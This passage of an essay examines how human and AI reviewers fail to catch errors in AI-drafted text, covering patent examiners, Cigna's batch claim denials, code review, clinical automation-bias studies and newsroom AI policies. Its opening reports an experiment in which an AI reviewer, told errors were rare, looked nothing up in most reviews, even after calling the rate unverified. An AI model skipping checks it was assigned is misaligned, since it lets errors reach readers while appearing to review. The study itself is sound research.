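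Lijo tested the prediction about over-trust on AI reviewers, with no human participants. One language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, drafted short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies, and Lijo put one wrong figure into some of them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the briefs and could look up the correct figures one at a time. Its instructions set each lookup at three minutes and each missed error at ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile once more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

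In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 briefs were faulty. When the reviewer knew this, it checked every brief and no errors got through. When its instructions gave the error rate as 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. In another version, the reviewer was also instructed to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through only when it hadn't looked up such a line.

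One result went against the model. The formula predicts that the reviewer will lengthen its checks gradually as the stated error rate rises, but the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, switching near the break-even point. This may reflect how a program follows instructions that specify how much an error matters, more than how review works in general. Editors rarely know how much an error will matter, and they miss things for reasons unrelated to calculation.

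### Patent examiners with half the time

The best evidence about people comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office in the years before language models. An examiner there searches earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. If she can't state a proper ground for rejection, the law requires her to grant the patent, so approval is the default, much as it is for an editor with a queue. The office allots hours for each application, and an examiner gets 10 to 15% fewer with each promotion to a higher pay grade. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 had 45.1 hours, and one at GS-14 had 23.4.

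Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used this schedule as a natural experiment. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's decisions across grades. As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14 and their allotted time roughly halved, the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis separated promotion from experience. A smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents came from the examiners' own searches, and rejections for obviousness, which take the longest to prepare, made up a smaller share of all rejections.

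The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Some inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where standards are similar but examiners spend more on each application. American patents granted by examiners at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted at GS-7, a relative drop of about 16%. The foreign offices are only a benchmark, so this doesn't prove that any particular patent was invalid.

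Senior examiners also face less supervision and might have grown careless. Frakes and Wasserman answer both objections well. Grants also rose after the earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Within a grade, where the hours stayed the same, grant rates eventually fell over the years, whereas growing carelessness would have raised them.

I am not sure how much of this applies to editors, because they have far less time for each item. An examiner who goes from 45 hours to 23 can still read the whole application, but an editor who goes from three minutes to ninety seconds may not finish the story. If anything, I expect the effect on editors to be larger.

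Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in legal costs, according to a review on the law site Jotwell. Most of the people who would save that money do not work at the patent office.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's claims system, PxDx, was more than a decade old and did not use a language model. It compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and flagged the mismatches. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the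 patients' files, and one said that signing fifty took ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The former executive who helped design the system said reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the denials were wrong, and the company was unlikely to learn this from its patients. In an internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of them would appeal. One man appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test, and an independent reviewer found in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna did count how many cases each doctor handled, and it sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the totals.

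Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. In court it has argued that the lawsuits are mistaken about how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of one proposed class action and let the rest proceed. Some claims survived because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides were still gathering evidence, so no court has yet ruled in that case on whether a batch signature counts as a doctor's review.

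Cigna is an extreme case, and more review time alone would not have fixed the problem, because a doctor who sees only a list of mismatches can't tell whether a particular patient needed the test.

### Twice the code and no more reversals

The strongest evidence against this pessimism comes from software. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of changes per engineer. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3, and by the end the company was labelling about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

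The total number of changes more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. On these figures, the number of changes with a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number without one quadrupled. As the human share fell, the share reviewed by automated AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

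The share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, declined slightly, although the arithmetic of the illustrative desk implied that the results would be bad. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

A fault shows up as a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Faults that break something at once usually meet those conditions. If human comments had been stopping many of them, the revert share should have risen when the share of changes with human comments fell by nearly half. It didn't, so either the comments had caught few such faults, or the AI-written changes contained fewer, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. Any of these would be good news for the company, but we can't tell from the data which is correct.

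A revert rate is much less informative about faults that take a long time to surface, such as a security hole or code that nobody will understand in two years. He and his colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The number of reverts can also grow without the rate rising. They estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all changes per developer rose 1.8-fold. Someone who has to deal with each failure will notice the number of reverts more than the rate.

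Reviewers at this company did scrutinize AI-written code. After adjusting for size, AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments than the same author's other changes that month, and took about 20% longer from first review to approval. Other data suggest that review is thinning elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from early 2024. The fall included changes with no detectable AI involvement, as one would expect if both kinds of work draw on the same reviewers' time. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted changes written by a human with AI had received no comment or review from anyone else.

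Newspapers should be careful about taking comfort from the revert rate for code. Faulty code often fails in a way that its users can see, but a false quotation shows no sign of being wrong, even a year later. The newspaper equivalent of a revert is a correction, which usually begins with a reader who knows the truth and writes in. A newspaper's correction rate could therefore stay flat just because misquoted people have stopped complaining.

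### Who sets the volume

Naito does not expect hiring to solve the problem in patent offices, courts and scientific journals, because anyone may submit to them. If their workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito instead proposes limiting how much enters review.

But Naito limits the argument to cases where the people submitting work are an open population that the reviewing institution doesn't control. Naito gives AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff as an exception, since the hospital controls the caseload and its review capacity may keep pace with it.

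Most of the desks and clinics that sign AI drafts are outside it too. The newspaper itself, rather than a stranger, decides to produce 400 summaries a day, and it also sets the staffing and the depth of the check. When V × L exceeds C there, management has either chosen the overload or let it happen by setting the three numbers in separate meetings. The software company in He and colleagues' study had a public target for changes per engineer. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for the coverage and depth of review.

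An employer may reply that competitors publish more and that failing to keep up would lead to job losses. That could justify accepting more escaped errors, but it is still a choice that somebody can explain and defend. This also bears on whether the three managers in the library example were careless. Any of them could have used a stopwatch, a few dozen planted errors and the detection curve to estimate in a week roughly how many errors a three-minute check would miss.

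## Why a careful reader misses errors in a fluent draft

The detection curve describes a reviewer who searches with the same care until her time runs out. Real reviewers relax when drafts are usually right, and they seldom ask what a text leaves out. Extra time therefore probably helps less than the curve implies. Psychologists have studied these habits for decades, first in aviation and later in medicine. Experiments on people reviewing language-model text are newer and mostly small.

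### Four faulty replies

By 2025 more than 100 American health systems were using generative AI to help doctors answer patients' online portal messages. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each edited the drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them.

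Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes significant errors in four of the drafts. One had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

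In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies, including four that contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, the average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unedited. Others edited the reply but left the error in, so a record of edits is weak evidence that anyone checked the facts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

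Twenty doctors is a small sample. If 13 of them miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 43% to 82%. Four errors is also a small sample of what can go wrong in a reply. Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show whether they would have done better with a colleague's draft or a blank page. They also knew that no patient would read the replies, which may have made them less careful than usual. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts were faulty, and if faults are rarer in a real inbox, they may be harder to notice there.

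Clinicians in real clinics accept far fewer drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians in several live pilots used only 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one of these pilots, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. These low rates are reassuring about clinicians who can ignore a draft and write their own reply, but we can infer less from them about the drafts clinicians do use, which presumably looked right.

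### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows the first effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

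Training people to use AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

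Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice, so they probably overstate the harm from bad advice. Part of the gap reflects the benefit of good advice, and readers given no suggestion might have scored somewhere in between. A cleaner measure counts the cases in which experts who were right on their own switched to a wrong answer because of the machine.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about 7% of the time. A time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts still did better overall with the AI than without it.

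*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in it. In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who did not. The doctors who had the assessment evidently weren't copying it wholesale, though the comparison doesn't show how they would have handled a wrong one.

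An editor is more like these experts than like a paid online worker, so the most alarming figures probably don't apply to her. But effort also matters, and every correction is extra work for an editor with a quota. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

### Long shifts and rare faults

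In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial each second and occasionally jumped two steps. In a two-hour session, they missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this loss of vigilance, and it happens even to people who are trying to do well.

People miss more errors when a machine is usually reliable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to whatever usually works. Biro and colleagues suspected that this had happened to the doctors in their study, because most of the drafts were fine. They did not test the idea by comparing how many errors people catch early and late in a long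 session.

The low-prevalence effect is a separate problem in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in a short session. The usual explanation is that they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a target. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often the target appeared and found that misses fell and false alarms rose as targets became more common. In one of its studies, annotators missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items contained one.

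Combining several people's judgements reduced misses in most conditions, but not in that one. If each person is more likely than not to miss the target, a majority vote will usually miss it too. A newspaper that adds a second editor should therefore let either editor stop a draft. If each independently misses 60% of faults, only 36% of faults get past both. But editors who read the same smooth sentence are unlikely to be fully independent.

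On the illustrative desk, 5% of the drafts were faulty. Those annotators missed most of their targets even when targets were twice as common as that. Their task was different, so their miss rate doesn't carry over directly, but editors probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. A test with planted errors will therefore give too high a detection rate if it contains far more errors than the editors normally see.

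### Smooth prose

When a person writes badly, an editor can often take it as a sign that the facts need checking. A reporter who doesn't understand the council's budget tends to write a muddled paragraph about it, so the editor goes back to the figures. A language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so the editor loses this warning.

It is plausible that fluent prose makes careful readers miss errors, but the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias more likely. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) comes closer, because it measured how much people edited a text instead of asking whether they trusted it. Authors made fewer changes to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, and rated the AI versions more readable. But they may have made fewer changes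 because the AI versions needed fewer. To isolate the effect of fluency, an experimenter would have to put the same factual error into a smooth text and a clumsy one.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites experiments on German theses in which evaluators preferred identical texts when the label named a human author. So labelling a draft as AI-written might make an editor more sceptical of it in general, but it wouldn't help her work out which sentence to doubt.

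Fluency can also mislead a reader about how well she understands something. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent work in which people given fluent AI assistance felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. An editor who reads a clear summary may feel she knows the story when she knows only what the summary told her.

### Starting from someone else's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. For numerical judgements, researchers often measure it with the weight of advice:

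w = (F − I) / (A − I)

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first puts the tumour cells at 40%, the AI suggests 60% and she settles on 50%, w is 0.5. A w of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a w of 1 means she adopted it completely.

Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that it counted for more under time pressure. Giving advice a weight of one half is generally rational when the advice is independent and well meant, but it does harm when experts give wrong estimates the same weight as right ones.

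The pathologists had formed their own opinions before they saw the machine's output. An editor who starts by reading the summary has no earlier opinion to compare it with, so she can't tell how it has influenced her. The summary also shapes which facts seem important to her and the order in which she reads them. In one study that Hu and colleagues review, doctors' replies to patients became more alike when they worked from AI drafts. That is an improvement if the drafts are good, but it also suggests that each doctor was less likely to say what they would have said alone.

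A similar thing happens when a machine reviews the work first. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert programmers checked code with the help of a language model's review. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, because the model's comments had redirected their attention. They also saved no time.

### Facts that never reached the page

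Suppose the reporter writes that the council leader voted against closing the library. The summary gives the vote, the cost and the closing date, but leaves out how the leader voted. Every bullet point is true, but readers will probably assume that he supported the closure. Nothing in the summary would prompt the editor to look for the missing fact.

A link to the source solves only half of this problem. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) points out that a doctor can follow a link to check a model's claim about a patient. But to find out what the model left out, she has to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. All eight clinicians the paper's lead author had interviewed so far raised invented facts as a concern. Yet omissions were more than twice as common as inventions in one evaluation of an AI scribe cited in *Knowledge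 Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026).

People miss many omissions even when finding them is the task. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians the source and the model's summary and asked them to highlight anything important that was missing. In 38 reviews without further help, the clinicians spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each document and found 50.4% of the omissions. One found 70% and another 20%. All three were co-authors of the paper, so they understood the purpose better than an ordinary reviewer would.

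Only about 15% of the clinicians' highlights matched the researchers' list of omissions, which another AI model had made using a human-written summary as its guide. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore be disagreements about what belongs in a summary. Blame is also harder to assign for an omission than for a false quotation, which is plainly an error, because an editor can often reply that she had to leave something out.

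Whether people find omissions harder to catch than other errors is less clear. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note that the doctors in the patient-message study caught omissions and objective errors at roughly the same rate, but that comparison rests on four drafts. Fox and colleagues also collected other figures for human readers, and *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports a test in which radiologists looked for several kinds of seeded error, including omissions.

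| Reviewers | Faults | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors (Biro and colleagues) | Four errors in replies to patients | About 33% |
| Clinicians with the source open (Bedi and colleagues) | Important facts missing from summaries | 50.4% |
| Twelve radiologists (cited by Fox and colleagues) | Missing words in reports | 61.8% |
| Attending radiologists and residents (*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*) | Omissions, insertions, misspellings and left–right mix-ups in reports | 80.0% |
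| Senior radiologists (same test) | Same faults | 89.3% |

These tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern makes sense. A missing word usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, and a report that mentions the left lung in one line and the right in the next contradicts itself. A reader can catch these errors without knowing anything about the patient. The doctors who scored lowest had to recognise from their own knowledge that a plausible reply was wrong, while also answering the message.

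The gap between catching omissions and catching other errors is much clearer for AI reviewers than for people. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an AI reviewer a consultation transcript and two notes, one of them faulty. When the fault was something added or altered, the reviewers scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When something was missing, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. Several AI systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. A newsroom that relies on a second model to screen drafts may therefore get the least help with omissions.

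Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but their two methods still caught only 24.6% and 36.9% of the faulty notes, with a low rate of false alarms. The procedure replaces the vague question of whether anything is missing with a specific question about each fact. A person could do the same, but would have to read the full source to make the list.

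### When the model improves

A better model can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Its errors are rarer, which strengthens the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. The editor also trusts the model more because of its record. And the obvious errors are likely to disappear first, leaving the editor with the subtle ones.

If a model invents a court case, a lawyer can find out with one search. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes legal research tools that cite real cases for principles those cases do not support. A search finds the case and seems to confirm the citation, so the lawyer has to read the judgment to discover the mistake.

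Readers may still see fewer errors even if editors catch a smaller share of them. The two editors with 200 drafts a day and three minutes for each caught 4.5 of the ten faults and missed 5.5. If a new model made only five faults and each took twice as long to find, the editors' detection rate would drop from 45% to 26% on the exponential curve, but they would miss only 3.7 faults.

A model will reduce the number of errors that escape review if it removes a larger share of the faults than reviewers used to catch, even if reviewers now catch none. The doctors in the patient-message study caught about a third of the faults, so a model that removed more than a third would let fewer errors reach their patients. If better drafts made a team that catches 90% of faults stop reading, the model would have to remove more than 90% of them to reduce escaped errors.

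The test assumes that the number of drafts stays the same and that the remaining errors are no more harmful than the old ones. Neither assumption is certain. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has risen each year despite predictions that newer models would end the problem. More people now use AI to write filings, so the rate per filing may well have fallen even though courts have more filings with fabricated citations to deal with.

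Fewer errors do not make the signer's position any fairer. She increasingly answers for errors that a reasonable editor would also have missed.

### Knowing the story already

The reporters at Bergens Tidende can probably check a short version so quickly because they already know the story. An editor who is new to it may need most of her three minutes to learn what the reporter already knew.

No experiment appears to have compared the two on the same drafts, but indirect evidence suggests that the distance matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify independently. *Trusting the Tool* cites a related finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can increase it otherwise.

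The best evidence that an employer can help reviewers catch more errors comes from law. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking the paperwork in debt cases where a court may rule against someone who never responded to the lawsuit. An AI assistant helped them judge each legal requirement and cited the documents behind its answer. Reviewers using the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. Their reviews took 24% to 34% less time, and there was no evidence that they overlooked more. These reviewers had a definite list of requirements to check, and the citations showed them where to look.

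Knowing the source can also make a reader miss errors. People reading their own writing tend to see what they meant to write, which is a good reason for *Der Spiegel*'s rule against checking one's own work. Doctors also overlooked errors in notes they had dictated themselves. A reporter did not write the model's summary, so she is less likely to read her own intentions into it. But she knows how the council leader voted, and if the summary leaves that out, she may fill it in from memory without noticing that readers won't know it.

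Reviewers also miss errors because their memory of events fades. A doctor who signs a note straight after the consultation can recall whether the patient mentioned chest pain. If she signs twenty notes that evening, she may be barely better able to check them than a colleague who wasn't there, and she may start to remember what a fluent note says instead of what happened.

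## Newsrooms: what the policies promise and how many people carry them out

Most large news organisations promise that a person will check whatever a model writes for them. Their rules usually specify what kind of person must do the checking but leave out staffing, which determines how many drafts each person has to check. Newsrooms with nearly the same policy can therefore give a draft very different amounts of attention.

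### What the rules require

The German Press Agency, dpa (2026), has some of the most exact rules. A dpa journalist must first write and verify an original report. If a model then turns that report into a summary or an audio script, a journalist must edit the result and verify its facts before publication. dpa considers AI tools unsuitable for final fact-checking, so a second model cannot do this check instead.

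The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, has loosened its rules in stages. In 2023 it made its journalists accountable for accuracy and told them to treat a model's output as unvetted source material, as Barrett explained in *Standards around generative AI*. It then began to experiment with using a model to produce Spanish translations and other texts from AP stories, which AP journalists edit, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that a July 2026 revision allowed more uses, including early research, and required a journalist to review all output. By October AP had updated its standards again, as White noted in *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026).

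Reuters' Fact Genie tool scans press releases in seconds and suggests news alerts. An editor must approve each alert, and Reuters regards the journalist as responsible for what it publishes, according to WAN-IFRA's *From call centres to newsroom tools* (2025).

The New York Times requires any use of generative AI to begin with facts its journalists have vetted, and editors must review the result, according to principles reprinted by InPublishing. eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge* reports that staff may use a model to summarise an article but not to draft or significantly revise one. Freelancers may not submit anything a model has generated or modified, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents*.

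McClatchy, the American chain that cut more than 90 union jobs in 2026, removed its AI guidelines from the Miami Herald's website that April, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. On the information page inside its drafting tool, McClatchy still instructs staff to review the output before publication.

| Organisation | What the model works from | Who must check the result | Who answers for it |
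|---|---|---|---|
| dpa | A report that a dpa journalist has verified | A journalist, who must verify the facts | No particular person |
| AP | An AP story, for translations and summaries | A journalist | AP's journalists |
| Reuters | Press releases, for alerts | An editor | The journalist |
| New York Times | Facts that its journalists have vetted | Editors | The newspaper as a whole |
| McClatchy | Its reporters' published stories | A person, not further specified | Depends on whose name appears |

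Most of these rules require the model to start from material a journalist has already verified. This is sensible because it gives whoever checks a summary a reliable text to compare it with. Reuters' alerts are harder to check this way because they are based on press releases, which nobody in the newsroom wrote.

Except at dpa, the policies require only that somebody "review" or "approve" the text. An editor who reads a summary for style and never opens the story has arguably done that. Who answers for errors is also less settled than the table suggests. The New York Times says it is always responsible for what it reports, but according to Futurism, its 2026 note correcting an invented quotation said the reporter should have checked what the AI tool returned.

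None of these rules sets a minimum time for a check or a maximum number of drafts per editor. dpa's staff also have a practical guide with further binding instructions, so a newsroom may have internal limits. Without a limit, editors' workload can grow while the rule stays the same. Bullet-point summaries now accompany 94% of Reuters' major stories, up from 33%, according to Thomson Reuters' *The tools that keep Reuters journalists and its customers ahead*. Reuters journalists still have to edit and verify them. If the number of major stories hasn't changed, they have nearly three times as many summaries to check.

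The Guardian has come closest to setting a limit, probably without meaning to. MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code* reports that an earlier version of the code allowed AI-generated text in the paper's journalism only in exceptional circumstances, with a clear signal to readers and the explicit approval of the "relevant senior duty editor". The Guardian's *Editorial Code of Practice Guidelines* (2026) restricts that term to fourteen posts across Britain, America and Australia, beginning with the editor-in-chief. These editors also have newsrooms to run, so they are not going to approve hundreds of summaries a day.

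A newsroom can publish AI text that nobody has checked and still claim responsibility for it. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), which newsrooms can adapt, makes journalists responsible for everything they publish. It also allows chatbot answers to go out without prior review if the chatbot has safeguards and the editorial team monitors it regularly. No journalist approves these answers before they go out, so responsibility for them more plausibly falls on whoever decided to put the chatbot on the website.

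### McClatchy's content scaling agent

Early in 2026 McClatchy introduced a "content scaling agent", which uses Anthropic's Claude to rewrite stories its reporters have already published. An editor pastes in links to one or more stories and picks up to five target audiences. The tool can produce a bullet-point summary, a video script or an explainer with phrases chosen to rank well on Google. Versions run from 200 to 1,500 words.

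In an example from TheWrap, the Miami Herald published a story of nearly 1,100 words in April about a supermarket chain that might retire the scales customers use to weigh themselves. Eight days later it ran a 212-word version in bullet points. Reading both once at 240 words a minute takes about five and a half minutes. The reporter could check the short version faster, but after eight days she would remember less of what she had left out and why.

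At a meeting in March, McClatchy's vice-president of local news told staff, "We need more stories and we need more inventory."

Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that the Sacramento Bee newsroom learned of the tool only because an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own story. The reporter was a good choice to catch errors, but this was a poor way to introduce a policy. Unionised reporters across the chain began a byline strike, demanding that McClatchy keep their names off AI-written versions. Managers in many newsrooms agreed and put editors' names on them instead.

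The strike gave reporters control over the use of their names, but it may have made errors more likely to get through. If the reporter no longer works on the short version, an editor who knows the story less well has to check it. The risk is smaller if that editor also worked on the original, and larger if she is clearing a batch of stories from several desks.

In September McClatchy laid off 10 of the Idaho Statesman's 18 reporters and three of its four editors, Mills Rodrigo reports, leaving a staff of nine. Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s Post-Layoff Future* (2026) counts the same ten reporters out of 22 union members. The paper had one editor for every 4.5 reporters before the layoffs and now has one for eight. That editor also has to approve the AI versions, and the paper has no other editor to take over when that one is ill.

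A newsroom with fewer reporters can still produce as many AI versions, because an editor can make several from one story and keep reusing old ones. The Miami Herald may be the more worrying case. It lost 20 unionised journalists and five managers, about a quarter of its newsroom. A technical analysis that Mills Rodrigo cites found that AI-generated content made up as much as 20% of the articles on the Herald's and the Kansas City Star's sites.

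McClatchy hasn't told its remaining staff how it will use AI after the layoffs. The layoffs show how quickly a publisher can remove review capacity. Nobody has published an error count from before or after them, so we don't know how many more errors reached readers.

### Fifty-two articles under one name

On 8 October 2026 the business site Quartz published at least 52 articles under a single byline. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, puts the writer's output at around 20,000 words a day, apparently with heavy use of AI. The articles covered subjects including cybersecurity, stock market moves and the best dog breeds for children, and most were rewrites of material from elsewhere.

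One person producing 52 articles in an eight-hour day has 9.2 minutes for each. An average article of 385 words takes 1.6 minutes to read, and a 1,200-word source takes another five. That leaves about two and a half minutes to find the subject, instruct the model, compare the two texts and fix any errors. A twelve-hour day would leave about seven minutes. So she could just about read everything once, if nothing went wrong and she didn't have to phone anyone.

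A Fortune editor wrote more than 600 articles in eight months with AI, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. That is about three and a half per working day, or more than two hours for each. Working at this pace is a choice that using AI doesn't force on anyone.

A McClatchy editor can compare a summary with a story from her own company and ask the reporter about it. The Quartz writer, rewriting another outlet's article, can check only whether the rewrite matches the original. Nine minutes will seldom be enough to discover that the original is wrong, especially when the subjects range from drug research to dogs.

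Readers can't easily question the writer either. The byline has no photograph or biography, and the site gives no way to contact its owner by email. Someone else may be helping the writer or checking the articles before they appear. Readers know whom to blame because one name is on 52 articles, but they can learn very little from it about who checked them.

### The reporter first, then the editor

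Bergens Tidende publishes 15 to 20 of its reporters' own stories a day and for now lets a model write only the short versions. Trattner reports that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor's check adds a minute or two. These are again estimates by the paper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold. The paper and its owner, Schibsted, help to fund Trattner's research centre.

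If the estimates are right, the tool seems to save only a modest amount of time. The two checks together take from just over a minute to four minutes, and a reporter needs about four minutes to write a short version by hand. An editor would presumably check a handwritten version too, so the fairest comparison is between the time the reporter spends checking and the time the reporter would spend writing, and by that measure the tool does save some time. The total is small in any case, since 20 short versions a day would take at most 80 minutes to check, spread over everyone who wrote or edited a story.

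Vold guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the model has missed what the reporter considers the main point. AI reviewers are worst at finding omissions, but the reporter is unusually well placed to notice that the main point is missing. Vold says invented facts almost never occur. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that they are surprisingly common, but she was speaking of AI-generated content in general. Trattner can't tell whether Bergens Tidende has fewer errors because the task is narrow or because its checkers know the material.

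The newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way, which is encouraging, but as in any newsroom, some mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

At VG, Schibsted's national paper, a second model screens the AI suggestions for about 200 articles a day. If VG's rejection rate matches the one-in-six average for all the newsrooms that use the system, the second model keeps about 33 faulty or doubtful suggestions a day from reaching journalists. To calculate what share of faulty suggestions the model catches, Schibsted would also need to know how many of the accepted suggestions were faulty. The screen also has a drawback, because it makes faults rarer in what the journalists see, and people miss a larger share of faults when they are rare.

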